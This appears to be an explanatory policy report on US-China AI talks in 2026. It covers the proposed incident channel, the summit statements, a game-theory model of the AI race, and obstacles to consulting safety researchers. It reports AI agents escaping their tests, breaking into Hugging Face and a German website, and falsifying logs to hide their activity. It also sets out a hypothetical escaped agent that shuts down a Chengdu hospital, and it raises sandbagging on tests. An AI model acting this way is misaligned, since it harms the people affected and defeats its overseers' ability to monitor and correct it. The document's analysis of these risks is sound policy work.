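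Four months later the dialogue still had no formal structure, but the American agenda had changed. Washington intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report cited in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said he expected to discuss open-weight and closed models, and was willing to talk about "avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). By the end of September he had added uncontrollable agents to the possible subjects, according to *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (Yeni Şafak).

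The attack on Hugging Face in July is the most likely reason for the change. A researcher may have briefed Bessent on the attack, but Bessent could have learned enough from newspapers to put agents on the agenda.

### Four trade negotiators in New York

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. They met there because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. The bank took no part in the talks.

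Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate and did not suggest a treaty. Greer said the two sides had left chip export controls out of the talks. Working-level teams continued the talks on Monday, but Stanciuc does not name their members.

Chinese officials said much less. Li told reporters the talks had been "not bad". Xinhua's summary, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade talks in some detail and adds one sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It does not mention Bessent's proposal.

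The Chinese Commerce Ministry gave more detail on 24 September. Its spokesman said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had already held a first dialogue in Geneva, so this one was the first only under the trade mechanism. Four days later the ministry named He and Bessent as the leaders of the new dialogue (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

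A senior American official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent had the job because he and Greer were "the point guys on China". This has advantages because Bessent and He meet often, can reach their presidents quickly, and have made deals with each other before. Yang Tao did not have that kind of standing in 2024.

However, it ties AI safety to the trade relationship. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended military talks in 2022. The two governments would then lose their means of discussing AI incidents at a time when each was more likely to suspect the other of causing them.

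### The September agreement in two versions

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, and by the 26th both governments had published the results. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set up a channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

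The American and Chinese governments' accounts agree on the main points but differ in some wording. The American entries below come mainly from the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese entries come from statements by the foreign and commerce ministries.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
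| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | The two leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording and keeps writing "AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | Before the end of November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Place in wider policy | Part of a relationship in which the US intends to keep its lead in AI | A pathway to global governance, with a central role for the UN |

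Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*. Chinese officials kept using the old one. The difference does little harm as long as both terms mean AI in general. It could cause trouble if American and Chinese lawyers had to jointly define an "SI incident", because under a strict reading no such incident has ever happened.

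Xi said that the two leading AI powers were responsible for keeping the technology "under human control", while Trump spoke of a race that the United States had to win (Business Today, *Trump Xi meet*). Judged by these remarks alone, Xi was closer to the safety researchers' position, but Bessent proposed the incident channel, and Beijing did not say publicly whether it would accept until the summit was over.

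Greer told Al Jazeera that most governments have no department for AI, so it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong. He said a channel was needed, and compared it to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House. He expected another meeting on AI within a month. If one took place in October, neither government has publicised it.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent described his plans most fully at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, where he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that Americans should "harbor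 no illusions" about their differences with China.

Testing before release needs specialists more than the rest of this agenda does, because a Treasury official can negotiate a telephone line but could not explain how to tell whether a model is deliberately failing a test. The subject overlaps with the exchanges Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had proposed a few weeks earlier, though there is no public evidence that Bessent took it from him.

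The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026). Etnet reported no specific proposal from him.

Reports of the dinner differ on how far the channel had progressed. etnet wrote that the two sides had already set up a mechanism for direct contact after a serious incident. iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) reported that the Americans hoped to build one with China. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish a channel. The more cautious accounts are more likely to be right, because a few days later AFP still described the channel as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to advance.

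### Shenzhen, and a promise that only one side has described

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke in his opening remarks about Iran, oil shipments, the trade balance and American farmers, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi raised AI, Taiwan, drugs and online fraud. They probably spent no more than a few minutes on AI, because they covered so many subjects and spoke through interpreters.

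The next day Bessent announced what he considered a major achievement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
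- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a small drone choosing a single target, and perhaps a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile. The other two would probably allow both. All three require less than the Lima statement did, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation.

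In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua, Xi asked the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely on the safety risks of AI. He also repeated that AI must remain under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement.

Xi may have made a specific promise about weapons that Xinhua did not report. It is at least as likely that he made his usual general remark, Trump agreed, and Bessent applied it to the military. A joint text would show which happened, but neither government has published one. The Lima commitment is therefore still the stronger of the two, even though it covers only nuclear weapons.

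That week, Trump told the assembled leaders that AI needed watching but that the United States opposed strict regulation of any kind, according to an AFP report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The summit may have been the exchange that the White House had promised would happen by November, which is how The Korea Times read the September fact sheet. But a conversation between two presidents is poorly suited to comparing test methods, and officials appear to have planned a separate session.

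The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed a dialogue for 27 November. Their teams had held several rounds of preparation, in person and online, on the agenda, topics and attendees. The article gives no location, and no other known report gives the date. A Caixin opinion article by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), gives the date some support, because on 24 November, five days after the summit, its photo caption still described the next dialogue as due that month. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had promised in New York.

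It is unclear whether the session took place. China's Commerce Ministry usually announces meetings under the trade mechanism soon after they happen. On 19 November it confirmed that the new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier (Global Times, *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). The ministry also reported on a farm trade meeting in Beijing the day after the meeting ended (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that officials postponed the session or kept it quiet. They have some reason to be discreet, since a frank exchange about recent incidents could embarrass companies in both countries.

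Trump and Xi could next discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They have to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce there, which could again leave little time for AI.

### Who represents the specialists

Neither government has published a full list of participants for any of the 2026 talks. The published accounts name Bessent, Greer, He and Li, and refer to everyone else as teams or working-level officials. They do not mention CAISI, CnAISDA or any outside researcher. Technical staff from either country could have attended with the four principals or helped write their notes.

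CAISI would be the obvious choice for the American side, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, does not lead on China. Lutnick ran the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, while Bessent prepared for New York. The two have also disagreed over chips, although Bessent played this down after Shenzhen. Bessent could get technical advice without Lutnick's help, because he sits on the Super Intelligence Force with Sean Cairncross, one of the White House officials who now help run CAISI.

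He Lifeng may also be able to reach specialists through the National Development and Reform Commission, which he headed until 2023 and which is suspected of backing CnAISDA. If the governments compare test methods, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI would have more to share with each other than the trade negotiators.

Company leaders had a chance to speak to both presidents at the White House dinner for Xi in September, though the dinner was not a negotiation. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, who sat at the two presidents' table. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, also attended. No independent researcher is known to have had a similar chance.

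### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents on security tasks. One agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The admissions system fails, and the hospital starts turning ambulances away. Its technicians see commands arriving from rented servers in the United States.

A milder case has already occurred. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As a US ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government, but Chinese officials would have to consider that possibility immediately if a similar breach happened in China.

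The incident channel can help only once the company discovers that its agent is responsible. In July OpenAI took more than a week to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own test. If the company took as long here, Washington would have nothing to report while the hospital was in trouble.

Once the company knew, it would have to tell the US government. Such reporting is voluntary under October's federal guidance, but the Super Intelligence Force is considering making it a legal requirement. Reports under California's law go to a state office. Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic reporting by major AI companies before the channel could work, and the United States does not yet have it at the national level.

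Beijing would probably hear about the attack on the hospital sooner. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Officials would learn from the report that someone had attacked a hospital, but not that an AI agent had acted without instructions. The first message through the channel might therefore be a question from Beijing. American officials would have to answer before they knew the facts, so they would need to be able to say "we are checking" without sounding evasive.

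The two governments must also decide what counts as an incident, and they have published no definition. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu case belongs to the first group. The distinction matters for reporting because a government would have no reason to report an attack it had ordered.

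Besides a definition, officials would need to know when to call, and the specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Under that threshold, the Americans would have to call as soon as they learned that the agent had entered the network. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That standard would not require a call about an agent that only read some files. Bessent's proposal was limited to national security events, so it might exclude the case altogether unless the hospital treated soldiers or counted as critical infrastructure.

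A low threshold would produce many calls about trivial break-ins, and officials might stop taking them seriously. A high one could delay the first warning until after patients had died. The governments could start with a low threshold for technical staff and a higher one for ministers. Sisson proposes that the most dangerous cases, such as an agent in the systems that control nuclear weapons, reach both leaders quickly.

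Each government also needs someone competent to answer the call. The United States could use CAISI or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and China could use its national computer emergency response centre. CnAISDA would be a poor choice unless it now has its own staff. Neither government has said publicly who will answer.

These staff would compare the hospital's records with the company's to establish what the agent had done and whether it was still active. That can be difficult if the agent has tampered with the records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Safety researchers who have studied such behaviour would be more useful here than in almost any other part of the official talks.

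The hardest task would be convincing Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered the intrusion. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government could convince the other of this. Washington could say the intrusion was an accident, but a deliberate attacker would say the same. The company's full logs would be better evidence, because they would show the task the company had set and each step the agent took. But they might also reveal how the company trains its models and which unpatched flaws the agent had used. Chinese intelligence could exploit those flaws before anyone fixed them.

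To deal with this, the governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, such as the time of the first intrusion, the addresses used, and proof that the company had shut the agent down. There is no public evidence that negotiators have discussed such a list. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a tense period would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The reverse case could be worse. Someone in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model, run it as an agent and lose track of it, and the agent could then disable a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese developer would have no logs and might never have heard of the user. Beijing would not know about the agent, so it could neither warn Washington nor order the agent to stop. Bessent already describes some Chinese models as "dangerous" and says attackers are using them, so American officials might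 be slow to believe that China was not involved. The channel could still help if Chinese engineers used it to tell the Americans which model was running and how it usually behaves.

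## What stands in the way

Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, says that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Officials in both countries often see AI as a race, so a researcher who recommends slowing down is asking them to risk losing it. Suspicion between the governments, legal risks, disputes among experts, campaign money and secrecy also limit contact between policymakers and safety researchers, to varying degrees.

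### The race as a two-player game

If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may take the lead. An American official who follows a researcher's advice to slow down could therefore help China, and a Chinese official can reason the same way about the United States.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose each government can race or slow down to make its AI safer. A government scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 1 if it slows down alone. Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by racing, and so does China whatever the United States does. Both therefore race and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

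These scores leave out loss of control, which could hurt both countries whichever one built the system. Suppose it would lower each government's score by 20 points, and its probability is zero if both slow down, 10 per cent if one races and 12 per cent if both do. Each government's expected score then falls by 2 points if one races and by 2.4 if both do.

| What the governments do | Scores without shared risk (US, China) | Scores with shared risk (US, China) |
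|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US races | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Only China races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

When the risk is shared, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If China slows down, the United States does better to slow down too, scoring 3 instead of 2. If China races, the United States still does better to race, because slowing down alone would give up the lead and remove little of the danger. The US choice therefore depends on how much it trusts China. With these scores, the United States should slow down if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is above 37.5 per cent.

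The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning works with others. Suppose the probability of disaster is p with one racer and q with two, and a disaster means a loss of L points. If its rival slows down, a government should do the same when pL is greater than the one point it would gain by racing. If its rival races, it should still slow down when (q − p)L is greater than one point, and raising q from 12 to 20 per cent would be enough to meet that condition. If p were only 1 per cent and q 2 per cent, both governments should race, as in the original game.

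President Trump talks as if the risk were close to zero. In mid-September 2026 he told Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, that the United States must beat China and that "The whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. If the risk is that low, he is right to race. But safety researchers try to estimate that risk, so officials need to hear from them before deciding whether it is low enough to justify racing.

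Listening to safety researchers may still be politically risky. Trump told Huang that critics were playing into the hands of people who wanted to stop AI, and that "could also be China". An official who thinks the president sees warnings as helping China may not want to be seen asking for them.

Bessent puts more weight on the consequences of losing. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). He made his remark that nothing else would matter in September, when he also said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In the game, this means a much lower score for slowing down alone. If that score were −5 instead of 1 before counting the shared risk, the United States would have to be about 87 per cent sure that China would slow down too before doing so itself. But Bessent has also said that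 his country can discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026), so he evidently thinks a government can race and talk at the same time.

China also rejected the calls to slow down. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a slower pace, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He didn't say whether a slower pace would be safer. The question he was answering also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

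Mint reports that American technology leaders had combined the proposed slowdown with tighter curbs on Chinese developers. A Global Times editorial accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. Under such an offer, both countries would slow down, but China would also have to accept being behind. We can therefore infer little from Beijing's refusal about how it would answer a more equal proposal. Chinese AI executives have not made such a proposal, and they have generally not argued for slowing down as a safety measure.

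The game also depends on both countries running the same race. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) doubts that they are. He says American companies are focused on AGI, or human-level AI, while China concentrates on using AI throughout its economy. If he is right, the United States would lose less than officials fear by slowing its most advanced work. But Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by design.

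The race argument best explains why neither government has slowed down, but it explains the lack of consultation less well. In the same article, on 11 May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything. Within days Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue. The rivalry was as strong as before, but new evidence of danger from Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both capitals.

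### Distrust, chips and copied models

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released new export rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Developers use far more than that to train a frontier model. Shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

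The rules were due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the summit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work on them. Bessent's department was therefore helping to restrict Chinese AI in the same month he promised to share methods for testing it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

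American officials have their own complaints. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, which can reproduce much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. The White House said the copying deliberately strips out security protections, but did not accuse the Chinese government of approving it. Safety researchers in both countries have reason to care about the loss of those protections, but officials who believe the other side is stealing are unlikely to start by discussing that problem with it.

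Senator Richard Blumenthal fears that talks would lead to theft of intellectual property, and told Semafor he'd be "very wary" (*Debatable*). His worry about AI led him to propose licences in 2023, but it did not make him trust Beijing. Others expect China to use talks to stall. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing (*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*).

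Some former officials favour talking because they distrust China. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, who had handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation". She said talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what its failures are (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument answers Blumenthal quite well, since information can flow both ways. But she also spoke of learning China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which a Chinese security official would fear. Researchers invited to such talks might reasonably wonder whether they were there to reduce risks or to gather intelligence.

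Chris McGuire, who led work on AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, makes the most developed case against expecting much from talks. He argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing wants safety talks mainly to obtain technology and catch up. He cites China's record on arms control and thinks no limit on Chinese AI could be verified. He does not oppose talks, provided they are only about safety and Washington tightens export controls at the same time. If the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, he expects China would see limits on both countries as in its own interest.

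McGuire's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, a view that gives China little reason to negotiate from further behind. Kimmel thinks China is building up its nuclear forces to match America's because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position, and he sees the AI race as similar. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further and argues that the chip controls have failed, so the United States should seek a safety agreement now. The Wire China calls his argument provocative.

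Much of this distrust goes back to the 2024 meeting in Geneva. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Americans took the subject seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". McGuire writes that China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation, but it also included officials who write China's AI rules. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the complaints differently. He said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

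In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander suggest a way around the problem. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test models. Neither side would make concessions or promises, so there would be no commitments to verify. MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire agree that chip controls should stay out of the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

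Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible subjects for talks with China. Seven were former American officials with experience of such talks, and six were involved in unofficial talks or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave better than even chances to only two subjects, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. The poll is weak evidence because it was small and drew largely on Kimmel's contacts, but it fits the wider pattern in which people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less than researchers do.

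Distrust probably mostly explains why the official talks are so narrow. It is a much weaker excuse for neglecting researchers at home, because the White House does not need Beijing's cooperation to consult them.

### Visas, security laws and careers

None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States, and the two Chinese scholars on Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026 joined online. Both governments have made it harder for Chinese researchers to visit the United States. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support China's military, a description that could fit several leading technical universities. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear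 that they would reveal confidential information.

The best-known case about funding rules involves Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies heat transfer. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese connections when he applied for a government grant. They dropped the case a year later, and the Justice Department ended the programme behind it, the China Initiative, in 2022. His prosecution could make AI safety researchers who rely on federal grants wary of Chinese contacts.

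Chinese researchers have to consider the Counter-Espionage Law, which China widened in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. A researcher who has found that a Chinese model deceives its testers may not know whether the law covers that finding. Asking permission to discuss it abroad takes time, and refusing is the safest choice for an official.

American law can also keep foreign researchers from using the models themselves. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5. Amodei had already refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. He had good reason to be careful, because the model finds security flaws so quickly, but his refusal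 meant that Chinese scientists could study its behaviour only second-hand. American researchers can study Chinese models more easily because they can download most of them.

Suspicion about ties to China can push even powerful people out of their jobs. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The executive used to lead Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang's case involved much more than a conference invitation and does not show that ordinary scientific contact is dangerous, but it may still make a young researcher with no lawyers hesitate to accept such an invitation.

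Researchers have got around these barriers by meeting in third countries or by video. Famous professors can do this more easily than their students. The barriers probably help explain why the same few people keep attending the dialogues. But the documented cases are mostly from other fields, so nobody can say how many contacts the barriers have prevented.

### Experts who disagree

Some well-qualified people call superintelligence a distant worry and others warn about it, so officials can choose the advice they want to hear. Sanders invited Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra to brief senators in September 2026. All three think the danger is serious, and no known sceptic spoke. The White House put the venture capitalist David Sacks in charge of its study of AI risk. Both Sanders and the White House left out people who might have challenged their views.

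People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Cotra judged the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover. Irwin reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". Palihapitiya isn't a safety researcher, but he has a large audience, and a senator's office may give that at least as much weight as Cotra's investigation.

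Officials may also find it hard to tell where specialists disagree. An official can cite people who doubt that progress will stay fast to dispute a forecast of superintelligence in 2030, but those doubts don't rebut a warning about agents that already escape their tests. Even the forecasts in Bengio's international report vary enough that politicians can choose whichever they like.

Chinese officials seem to have had similar doubts. Sullivan said they were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He said they also found talk of misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". But Center told NPR in September 2026 that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that the leadership now speaks about them more openly.

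In other fields, governments act before experts agree. Finance ministers require banks to hold capital even though economists disagree about the next recession. Officials could similarly require tests for deception or self-copying without settling when superintelligence will arrive. Disagreement among experts makes it easier for officials to choose convenient advisers, but they still decide whom to choose. Choosing convenient advisers would be harder if a standing body made worried and sceptical experts answer each other in public, as the committee that Rand Paul proposed in September might have done.

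### Campaign money from both AI camps

Two networks of political groups with money from the AI industry fought over regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. Both use super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

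| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

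Bores, who wrote New York State's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks in that race (slightly less than Bloomberg's total), out of $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. A legislator elsewhere considering a similar law may well have taken his defeat as a warning. But more AI money supported Bores than opposed him, so the spending alone can't explain the result.

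The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. By late October the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many of them ran in safe seats.

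Other donors spent more. The crypto industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk put over $445 million into the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Some of this money overlaps with Leading the Future's budget, and much of it was not aimed at AI rules, so the figures can't simply be added together.

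Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's obedience either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the donors. But much of the public anger was about data centres and jobs, and politicians can respond to it without discussing loss of control.

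Money probably does more to stop bills than to stop conversations. A group that wants no new law needs only enough senators to block one, as Leading the Future's spokesman hinted by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes. It doesn't have to keep senators from meeting Hinton. But the money may also harm researchers, because Amodei helps fund the campaign for stricter rules. When independent researchers ask for the same rules, opponents can present them as allies of Anthropic.

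### Turnover in Washington and secrecy in Beijing

Several of the Americans who know most about official AI talks with China have left government. Center is now at Johns Hopkins University and McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem particularly interested until the spring of 2026. The new officials then had to learn from scratch a subject their predecessors had spent a year learning. CAISI's loss of two directors in about three months caused a similar setback on the technical side.

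Congress also has too little time. When Irwin wrote in early September, the Senate had about eight weeks of sessions left in the year and the House six. Members were also dealing with a large budget bill, the war with Iran and several ethics scandals. Researchers who failed to get a meeting that month may have been turned down because members were busy rather than hostile.

Partisanship is a smaller obstacle than it might seem from the briefing, which only one Republican attended. When Semafor asked senators in May about AI talks with China, Republican James Lankford supported them and Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, while Blumenthal, another Democrat, was wary. Public First backed a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, who has proposed testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. The election could widen the divide. Many Democrats won by attacking technology companies, and Senator Ed Markey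 is promising to send executives a large number of subpoenas. If Republicans come to see AI safety as part of these attacks, fewer of them will be willing to listen to researchers.

Chinese officials have more stable careers, but outsiders learn much less about what they do. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander repeated a rumour that Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, might lead China's side of the talks, but the job went to He Lifeng. If American specialists could not tell which senior leader would be in charge, they are unlikely to know which scientists advise him.

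Neither country's rules do much to let outsiders check what happens inside the laboratories. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. American law doesn't give evaluators that right either. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May, and the company learned of it weeks before the public did.

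Secrecy also makes the race harder to stop. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says people in the American AI community cannot believe China isn't pursuing AGI, and wonder whether its focus on everyday uses hides a programme "in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders think the focus is genuine. But an American official who has to judge whether China would slow down can't see what Chinese scientists tell their leaders or whether the leaders listen, so the official will probably assume the worst.
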